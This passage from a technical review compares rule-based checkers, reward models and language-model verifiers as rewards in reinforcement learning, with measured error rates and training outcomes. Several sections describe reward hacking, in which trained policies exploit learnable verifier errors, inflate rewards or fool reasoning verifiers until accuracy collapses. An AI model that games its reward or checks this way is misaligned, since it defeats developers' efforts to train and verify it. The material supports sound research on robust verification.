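The results also do not show how many of the reward model's errors came from the lack of a common threshold. If straight lines join the measured points, the acceptance rates imply that a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. Most of these comparisons are between responses to different problems. Tao and colleagues do not report how often a correct response outscores a wrong one to the same problem, where the prompt constants cancel.

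### The same reward model on different responses

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested the same reward model on grade-school problems from GSM8K and found nearly the opposite pattern. The model accepted very few wrong responses but rejected many correct ones.

| | Tao and colleagues | El Mansouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard to check | Grade-school |
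| Wrong responses | Language models' own mistakes | Correct answers with altered numbers |
| Threshold | 1 to 7 | 0 |
| Wrong responses accepted | 46.4% to 18.1% | 2.0% |
| Correct responses rejected | 8.3% to 37.6% | 39.2% |

The difference in thresholds cannot explain the gap in rejected correct responses. Lowering a threshold can only increase the number of responses a scorer accepts, so the lower threshold of 0 should have made the reward model more lenient than in the test by Tao and colleagues. With equal thresholds, the gap would probably have been wider.

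The choice of wrong responses better explains the low rate of wrong acceptances. Altering a number in a correct solution often leaves a visible contradiction, such as 3 × 4 = 13. A language model that makes a mistake usually carries it through the rest of the solution, which makes the solution harder to reject. In dice response C, for example, every step after the miscount is consistent with it.

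The reward model rejected many correct answers, which altered numbers cannot explain. Its scores may be lower on grade-school problems, since Bradley–Terry training does not fix a common zero point. The correct answers may also have been written in a style unlike its training data. Neither team tested these possibilities.

El Mansouri and colleagues applied the same threshold of 0 to two other reward models. The maths model accepted 21.6% of wrong responses and rejected 32.4% of correct ones. The code model accepted 53% of programs with deliberately added bugs and rejected 23.3% of correct programs. The researchers used these error rates to correct the rewards during training. This correction works best if the policy's real mistakes are about as easy to detect as the artificial ones, but the results of Tao and colleagues suggest that real mistakes may be harder to detect.

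### Whether Bradley–Terry probabilities are accurate

A reward model's scores also imply probabilities. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured how well calibrated these probabilities are for the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In the parts of the benchmark they used, each prompt has four responses, exactly one of which is correct.

To turn the scores into probabilities, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. For ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, it gives

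P(response *i* is best) = e^(*r*ᵢ) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂) + e^(*r*₃) + e^(*r*₄))

If the scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the top response has a 71% chance of being best. Halving all the scores leaves the same response on top but lowers its chance to 48%. Ranking accuracy is the same in both cases, but calibration differs because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong overall, highest for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and lowest for maths and for following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in maths because one small error can make an otherwise good response wrong.

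Calibration does not guarantee accuracy. A model that gave all four responses the same score would assign each a 25% chance of being best. Since exactly one in four responses is best, the model would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which one it is.

Calibration of this kind also doesn't turn a reward model into a verifier, because the four probabilities add up to 100% even if every response is wrong. If a policy wrote four wrong responses and the reward model scored them 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first would still get a probability of 71%. This test cannot detect the problem because every prompt comes with a correct response. Thies and colleagues also left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which a prompt can have several correct answers.

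### Answers rewritten without changing their meaning

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often rule-based checkers reject a correct answer because of its form. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, then used the checkers to compare each rewritten answer with its original. Any rejection is an error, so the test needs no human labels.

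The audit made 43 kinds of change to a set of 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Some of the changes made the answer wrong, to test whether the checkers would accept wrong answers. Two of the checkers are the Math-Verify library with different settings.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
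| Text, numerical and algebraic comparison in turn | 87.3% | Unreduced forms (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

Most of Math-Verify's failures therefore had little to do with mathematics. Its two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent answers, so two researchers using the same library could report quite different accuracies for the same policy. The checker that combines three methods never rejected an equivalent answer. It failed only when it crashed, timed out or could not read the answer, and so gave no verdict.

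That checker also systematically accepted some wrong answers. It accepts numerical answers within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was at least 10,000, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. Its overall acceptance rate for these answers, 16%, doesn't show this split.

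Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is said to handle, so the percentages do not all cover the same answers. About 40% of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers had almost the same rate.

Real responses do not contain every kind of rewriting in equal numbers, so these rates show where checkers are weak but do not measure how often they fail in use. In the test by Tao and colleagues, the Math-Verify library recognised 38.6% of correct responses and the verl module of the same name recognised 68.4%, which suggests that settings matter for real responses too.

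### Which way verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi compared error rates from many such tests. On MATH500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Software tests are also rule-based, but they more often accept faulty programs than reject correct ones, because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's tendency to reject correct responses or accept wrong ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model.

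They cite the result of El Mansouri and colleagues as evidence that model-based verifiers do not always lean towards accepting responses. But the same reward model accepted up to 46.4% of wrong responses in the test by Tao and colleagues, so whether a verifier leans towards accepting or rejecting can also depend on the threshold and the responses.

A verifier's error rate measured before reinforcement learning may be badly out of date by the end, because the policy's responses change as it learns and the error rate can vary with the responses being checked. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

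## What happens when each is used to train a model

To see how a scorer's mistakes affect training, researchers can train copies of one policy on the same prompts and change only the source of the reward. A test on fixed responses cannot show this, because the policy never learns from the scores.

### A reward model, a rule and a combination

Tao and colleagues ran this comparison with AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model whose thresholds they had tested, and verl's math_verify, the most accurate rule-based checker in that test. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on maths problems and compared three rewards: the reward model's score, the checker's 0 or 1, and HERO, which combines the two.

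HERO uses the checker to sort the responses to a problem into accepted and rejected ones. Within each of these sets, it rescales the reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1:

*s* = (score − lowest score in the set) / (highest score − lowest score + a tiny constant)

The reward is then

- −α + 2α*s* if the checker rejected the response
- 1 − β + 2β*s* if the checker accepted it

For problems that are easy to check, Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05. Rejected responses then score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected response can never outscore an accepted one. The table applies this to the dice question, using the reward-model scores from earlier.

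| Response | Checker | Reward-model score | HERO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full working, 1/6) | Accepts | 2 | 1.05 |
| B (only "6/36") | Accepts | 0 | 0.95 |
| C (polished, 1/12) | Rejects | 1 | 0.05 |
| D (only "1/4") | Rejects | −1 | −0.05 |

With HERO, both correct answers score above the average of 0.5 and C scores below it, so training no longer promotes C. A still scores slightly higher than B because of its explanation.

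HERO also gives a signal when every response is wrong, where a rule alone would give none. In the earlier example of such a group, HERO rescales the scores 1, 0, 0 and −1 to 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which undoes the rescaling and restores the original advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The checker therefore limits the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both accepted and rejected responses.

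Tao and colleagues trained on three sets of 2,000 problems: easy to check, hard to check, and an even mix of the two. They called a problem hard to check if a generated solution had failed the rule-based check, so the hard set may also include problems that are difficult to solve but easy to check. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easy-to-check answers and two with hard-to-check answers. GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check answers against reference answers.

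| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | None | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Rule | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Rule | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
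| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| Mixed | Rule | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

The policies trained on easy-to-check problems with the reward model and with the rule differed by 2.5 points on the hard-to-check tests. With about 1,000 test questions, that is roughly one standard error. HERO's 9.2-point lead over the rule is much too large to be sampling error in the test questions, though it comes from one training run per reward. With another starting model, OctoThinker-8B, the lead was only 2.3 points.

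The reward model did fairly well on its own because GRPO compares only responses to the same problem. In one batch of training responses to easy-to-check problems, the reward model scored a response that the rule accepted above one that the rule rejected 79% of the time, averaged over problems. The median was 92%, so the reward model ranked responses well on most problems and badly on a few.

Part of HERO's advantage may come from correct answers that the rule fails to recognize. Tao and colleagues also trained a policy using a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the verifier, with no reward model. That policy scored 62.5% on the hard-to-check tests, achieving more than half of HERO's gain over the rule.

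The way HERO combines the rewards also mattered. On one of the hard-to-check benchmarks, policies trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, about the same as a policy trained on the rule alone (61.0%). HERO reached 73.2%. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger did not improve this result.

The difference between the reward model and the rule is larger after longer training. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps. Over the same period, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. The table gives a much better result for this combination, presumably from an earlier point in training. On easy-to-check problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

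### Complex answers need a stronger verifier

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compares three verifiers as rewards: Math-Verify, the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter general-verifier, and GPT-OSS-120B, a strong general-purpose model. All three judge correctness against a reference answer.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on two datasets. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, mostly with numerical answers. The Principia Collection has about 249,000 machine-written graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The table shows the model's average accuracy on a range of maths and science benchmarks, which was 13.3% before this training.

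| Verifier used as the reward | After training on DeepScaleR | After training on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of verifier changed the result by less than two points when answers were simple and by 22 points when they were complex. Math-Verify often fails to match correct complex answers to the reference, so a policy trained with it gets little reward for them. In one case, it rejected a formula that differed from the reference mainly in the name of an index variable.

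More surprisingly, the policy trained with general-verifier ended up worse than it started, with its accuracy on AIME 2024 falling from 12.5% to 0.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues had also tested the verifiers on 168 answers about which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. On these, general-verifier agreed with human judgments 83% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B 95%. Both recognised over 90% of the equivalent answers, but 17% of the answers that general-verifier accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

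Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage, but not every imperfect verifier does. When Tao and colleagues used the same general-verifier as a reward on easy-to-check problems, the resulting policy scored 58.4% on the hard-to-check tests, slightly better than the policy trained with their rule.

GPT-OSS-120B may also have had an advantage on the Principia Collection. It had generated the problems and produced the reference answers by majority vote over eight attempts, so its judgments of which answers are equivalent shaped the dataset.

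### Equal at selecting, unequal as rewards

Best-of-N selection depends only on which response gets the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the responses. Shum and colleagues found that this difference matters for coding agents. Two early versions of their scorer improved best-of-N selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as rewards, the first steadily improved the agent, while the second made training unstable until it collapsed.

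A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a bug fix, and the first two are correct:

| Attempt | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both scorers select the first attempt. The average score is 0.5 in both cases, so under GRPO, Scorer 1 promotes the two correct attempts and discourages the two wrong ones. Scorer 2 promotes one correct attempt and one wrong one, and discourages the other two.

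The two real scorers differed in the same way. The first had an AUC 0.095 higher, so it more often scored a successful attempt above a failed one, and its calibration error was about a third as large. Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward needs both good ranking and good calibration. Their experiment does not separate the effects of the two, and ranking may matter more, because they trained with a relative of GRPO that, like GRPO, subtracts the group's average score. This cancels any error that shifts all the scores on a task by the same amount.

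The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with four kinds of feedback. One kind added the score from SWE-RM, their final scorer, to a reward based on software tests. The score ranged from 0 to 1, and the test reward was 1 for passing, 0 for failing and −0.5 for not finishing. The table shows the share of tasks solved on two of the benchmarks.

| Feedback | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
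|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| A scorer with lower AUC and worse calibration | 21.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the model trained with both tests and SWE-RM solved 54.8%, and the model trained with tests alone solved 51.8%. The model trained with SWE-RM alone improved faster at first but levelled off lower, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in SWE-RM's scores.

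Best-of-N results can also hide the effect of the training data. Mixing Claude's attempts with Qwen3-Coder-Flash's own greatly improved calibration but raised the share of tasks solved by best-of-32 selection by only one point, from 58.6% to 59.6%. Shum and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning with each data mix, so the evidence that the mix affects the trained policy is indirect.

### The case that imperfect verifiers are good enough

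Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate a lot of error in the rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and deliberately corrupted the rewards. In the main experiment, they chose a random share of prompts and inverted every test result for every response to them. They redrew the errors each time a prompt came up and evaluated the model with the correct tests.

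Without errors, the policy's average test score late in training was 0.890 out of 1. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the score stayed within 0.01 of that figure. It was about 0.02 lower with 30% inverted and dropped substantially with 40%. Each setting had three to six runs, and the 95% confidence interval at the 20% error rate includes losses of up to 0.029.

Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*, where *A* is the correct advantage. When *p* is 20%, the average signal still points in the right direction but is 60% as strong as it would be without inversions.

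Errors on single responses do more harm. Suppose all four responses in a group are wrong. Inverting the whole group gives each a reward of 1, so the advantages are still zero. Inverting only one gives that response an advantage of 1.73, and training promotes a wrong answer. The results fit this explanation, although most settings other than whole-group inversion had only one or two runs:

| Source of error | Best average test score |
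|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| 10% of groups inverted | 0.891 |
| 10% of individual responses inverted | 0.864 |
| 10% of individual test results inverted | 0.854 |
| 30-billion-parameter model predicts the test results | 0.871 |
| 4-billion-parameter model predicts the test results | 0.704 |

The last two rows involve a real verifier's mistakes. The smaller model's mistakes were far more harmful than the random ones, but training with that model as the verifier still raised the policy's score above its initial 0.487.

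Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested real verifiers on medical, legal and financial questions that have no single right answer. Each question comes with a rubric, and the verifier decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted sum of the criteria met, so it can cover style and completeness as well as correctness. The researchers screened 52 language models as verifiers, chose 12, and used them to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Three expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6, graded the results.

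Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier scored an average of 1 point out of 100 below the best policy in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the expensive models. Using the cheapest verifier that agreed with the expensive models on at least 80% of criteria cut the cost by 99.7%, but widened the average gap to 2.7 points. On one set of medical questions, the gap was 6.2 points, and the policy achieved less than half of the available improvement.

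The researchers picked Gemma after seeing how well its policies did, so a developer starting a new project could not count on the same result. They also did not train a policy with any of the expensive models, and such a policy might have done better.

A verifier's agreement with the expensive models was a useful but incomplete guide to how well it would work in training. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma was among the best, but the same policy trained with Qwen3 8B, a copy of its own starting model, was worse after training than before. Very weak verifiers also harmed the policy in some runs.

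The xVerify models of Chen and colleagues are further evidence that accuracy on fixed tests poorly predicts training results. They judge answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained with xVerify as the reward scored only 0.8 points higher than one trained with Math-Verify. One reason may be that Math-Verify mostly rejects correct answers in unfamiliar formats, but a policy can learn to use a format it accepts.

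### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Gupta and Joshi reconcile many of these results by asking whether the policy can learn to produce the error. Suppose first that it cannot, because errors occur at random. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of wrong responses and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, the average reward is *a* for a wrong response and 1 − *b* for a correct one. The difference between them is

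*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

With no errors, *J* is 1. If both error rates are 20%, *J* is 0.6, so correct responses still receive more reward on average and training still moves the model towards them, but more slowly. When *J* is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when *J* is below 0, wrong responses receive more reward on average.

Experiments broadly agree. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions inverted, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted, even though *J* was 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps or includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

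*J* is a poor guide if errors depend on some feature of the response. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every response with a certain feature, which 1% of the policy's responses have. It accepts 1% of wrong responses, so *J* is 0.99. If the policy solves 20% of problems, responses with the feature receive an average reward of 1, and the others receive 0.2. Training therefore makes the feature more common, which raises the verifier's error rate.

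Egashira and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, planted errors like this in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks. One error reduced the policy's final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With another, it was 64.3%. A third error worked only half the time, and the policy did not learn to use it. The damage from each error depended on how common the feature was at the start and how much extra reward it earned.

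Some errors depend on the question, and the policy cannot exploit them. In one experiment, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of wrong reference answers grew.

The whole-group errors in the study by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye did little harm because they were random and changed each time, so the policy had no pattern to learn. A policy trained with general-verifier on complex answers lost abilities it had before, and it may have done so by learning to exploit a pattern in the verifier's errors, since random errors at the rate measured in that verifier should mostly have slowed learning. Aggarwal and colleagues did not show that the policy was exploiting the verifier, so this explanation remains a guess.

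The same verifier can also have different effects in different runs. In one group of ten runs that differed only in random seed, five collapsed, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against. Gupta and Joshi add that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most used maths problems.

### Whether reasoning makes a verifier easier to exploit

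Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with several verifiers. A rule checked each answer first, and a language model rechecked only the answers the rule rejected. To see whether the policy was exploiting the verifier, they regularly compared the training reward with GPT-4o's judgments of the same responses.

The researchers tested one of the second-opinion models, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, before and after fine-tuning it to check answers. Among answers that the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct ones the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and fewer of the answers it accepted were wrong.

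| Second-opinion verifier | Policy's best average on maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (rule only) | 55.0% |
| Reasoning model, not fine-tuned | 57.3% |
| Reasoning model, fine-tuned | 55.6% |

The more accurate verifier thus produced a worse policy. After about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply while the scores based on GPT-4o's judgments did not, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed. The same problem appeared on a second maths dataset and on science questions, where the policy ended slightly below its starting score.

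Huang and colleagues repeated the maths experiment with a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run, and the policy was still improving at the end. When the researchers gave the verifiers answers designed to fool them, the fine-tuned reasoning model accepted 18.8% on average and the xVerify model accepted 0.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a response more opportunity to influence the verdict, and they recommend verifiers that answer directly.

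These results are stronger evidence than the opposite claim in ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking*, which gave no measurements to support it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the xVerify model was twice as large and had different training data. Chen and colleagues trained it on responses from 15 models to questions from 17 benchmarks, whereas the fine-tuned reasoning model learned from one strong model's answers to 1,000 maths questions. Most of the wrong answers in the reasoning model's training data were probably genuine attempts at the problem, unlike those it later accepted as correct.

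Size and general ability matter too. Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model that wrote out its reasoning, accepted only 1.2% of the answers designed to fool it. Huang and colleagues call xVerify "discriminative", but it writes a verdict rather than producing a scalar score, so their result provides little evidence about scalar reward models. One such model, AceMath-7B-RM, collapsed in Tao and colleagues' experiment on hard-to-check problems.

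### Keeping the training data up to date

A verifier used as a reward needs wrong responses from the current policy in its training data. A verifier trained only on other models' errors learns to reject those errors, but the policy may learn to make different ones, especially any that the verifier accepts. The verifier needs new examples as training continues, because the policy keeps changing.

Aggarwal and colleagues report that a judge trained on the policy's own responses was a better reward than one trained on other models' responses. It was also better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without such training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for wrong responses that a judge accepted, then fine-tuned it to reject them. During later reinforcement learning, the average number of wrong responses the judge accepted fell from 655 to 42 per run, and no run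 collapsed because of them. But a new search found other wrong responses that the improved judge accepted up to 31% of the time, so one round of this fine-tuning was not enough.

The policy's own responses should supplement the older data. Shum and colleagues generally got the best ranking from a mixture of the two, and a verifier trained only on recent mistakes could lose its ability to reject earlier ones. The new data should also include correct responses, preferably to the same questions, because the verifier could otherwise learn to reject anything written in the current policy's style.

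Developers can find the most useful negative examples by checking responses the verifier has accepted, since these include every error that training might reinforce. A stronger model or a person can compare these responses with the reference answers. If a random sample of 300 accepted responses contains no wrong ones, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted responses are wrong at that point in training. Developers have to repeat the check because a rare error can become common within a few hundred steps.

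Occasional checks may come too late if they are the only protection. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one every tenth step prevented the milder failures. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded.

Reward models also need recent responses, as Lambert advises for preference pairs, but labelling them takes more work than labelling responses for a verifier. A reference answer stays valid when the policy changes, so it can be reused to label each new batch of responses, but new preference pairs need new judgments about which response is better.

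Researchers have not yet measured how much a verifier gains from regular updates. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against learnable errors during reinforcement learning, and each covered one task or a few models. They also caution that, for verifiers with reference answers, drift in error rates during training is still a hypothesis. The evidence for it comes mainly from a verifier that had no reference answers and was tested outside reinforcement learning.
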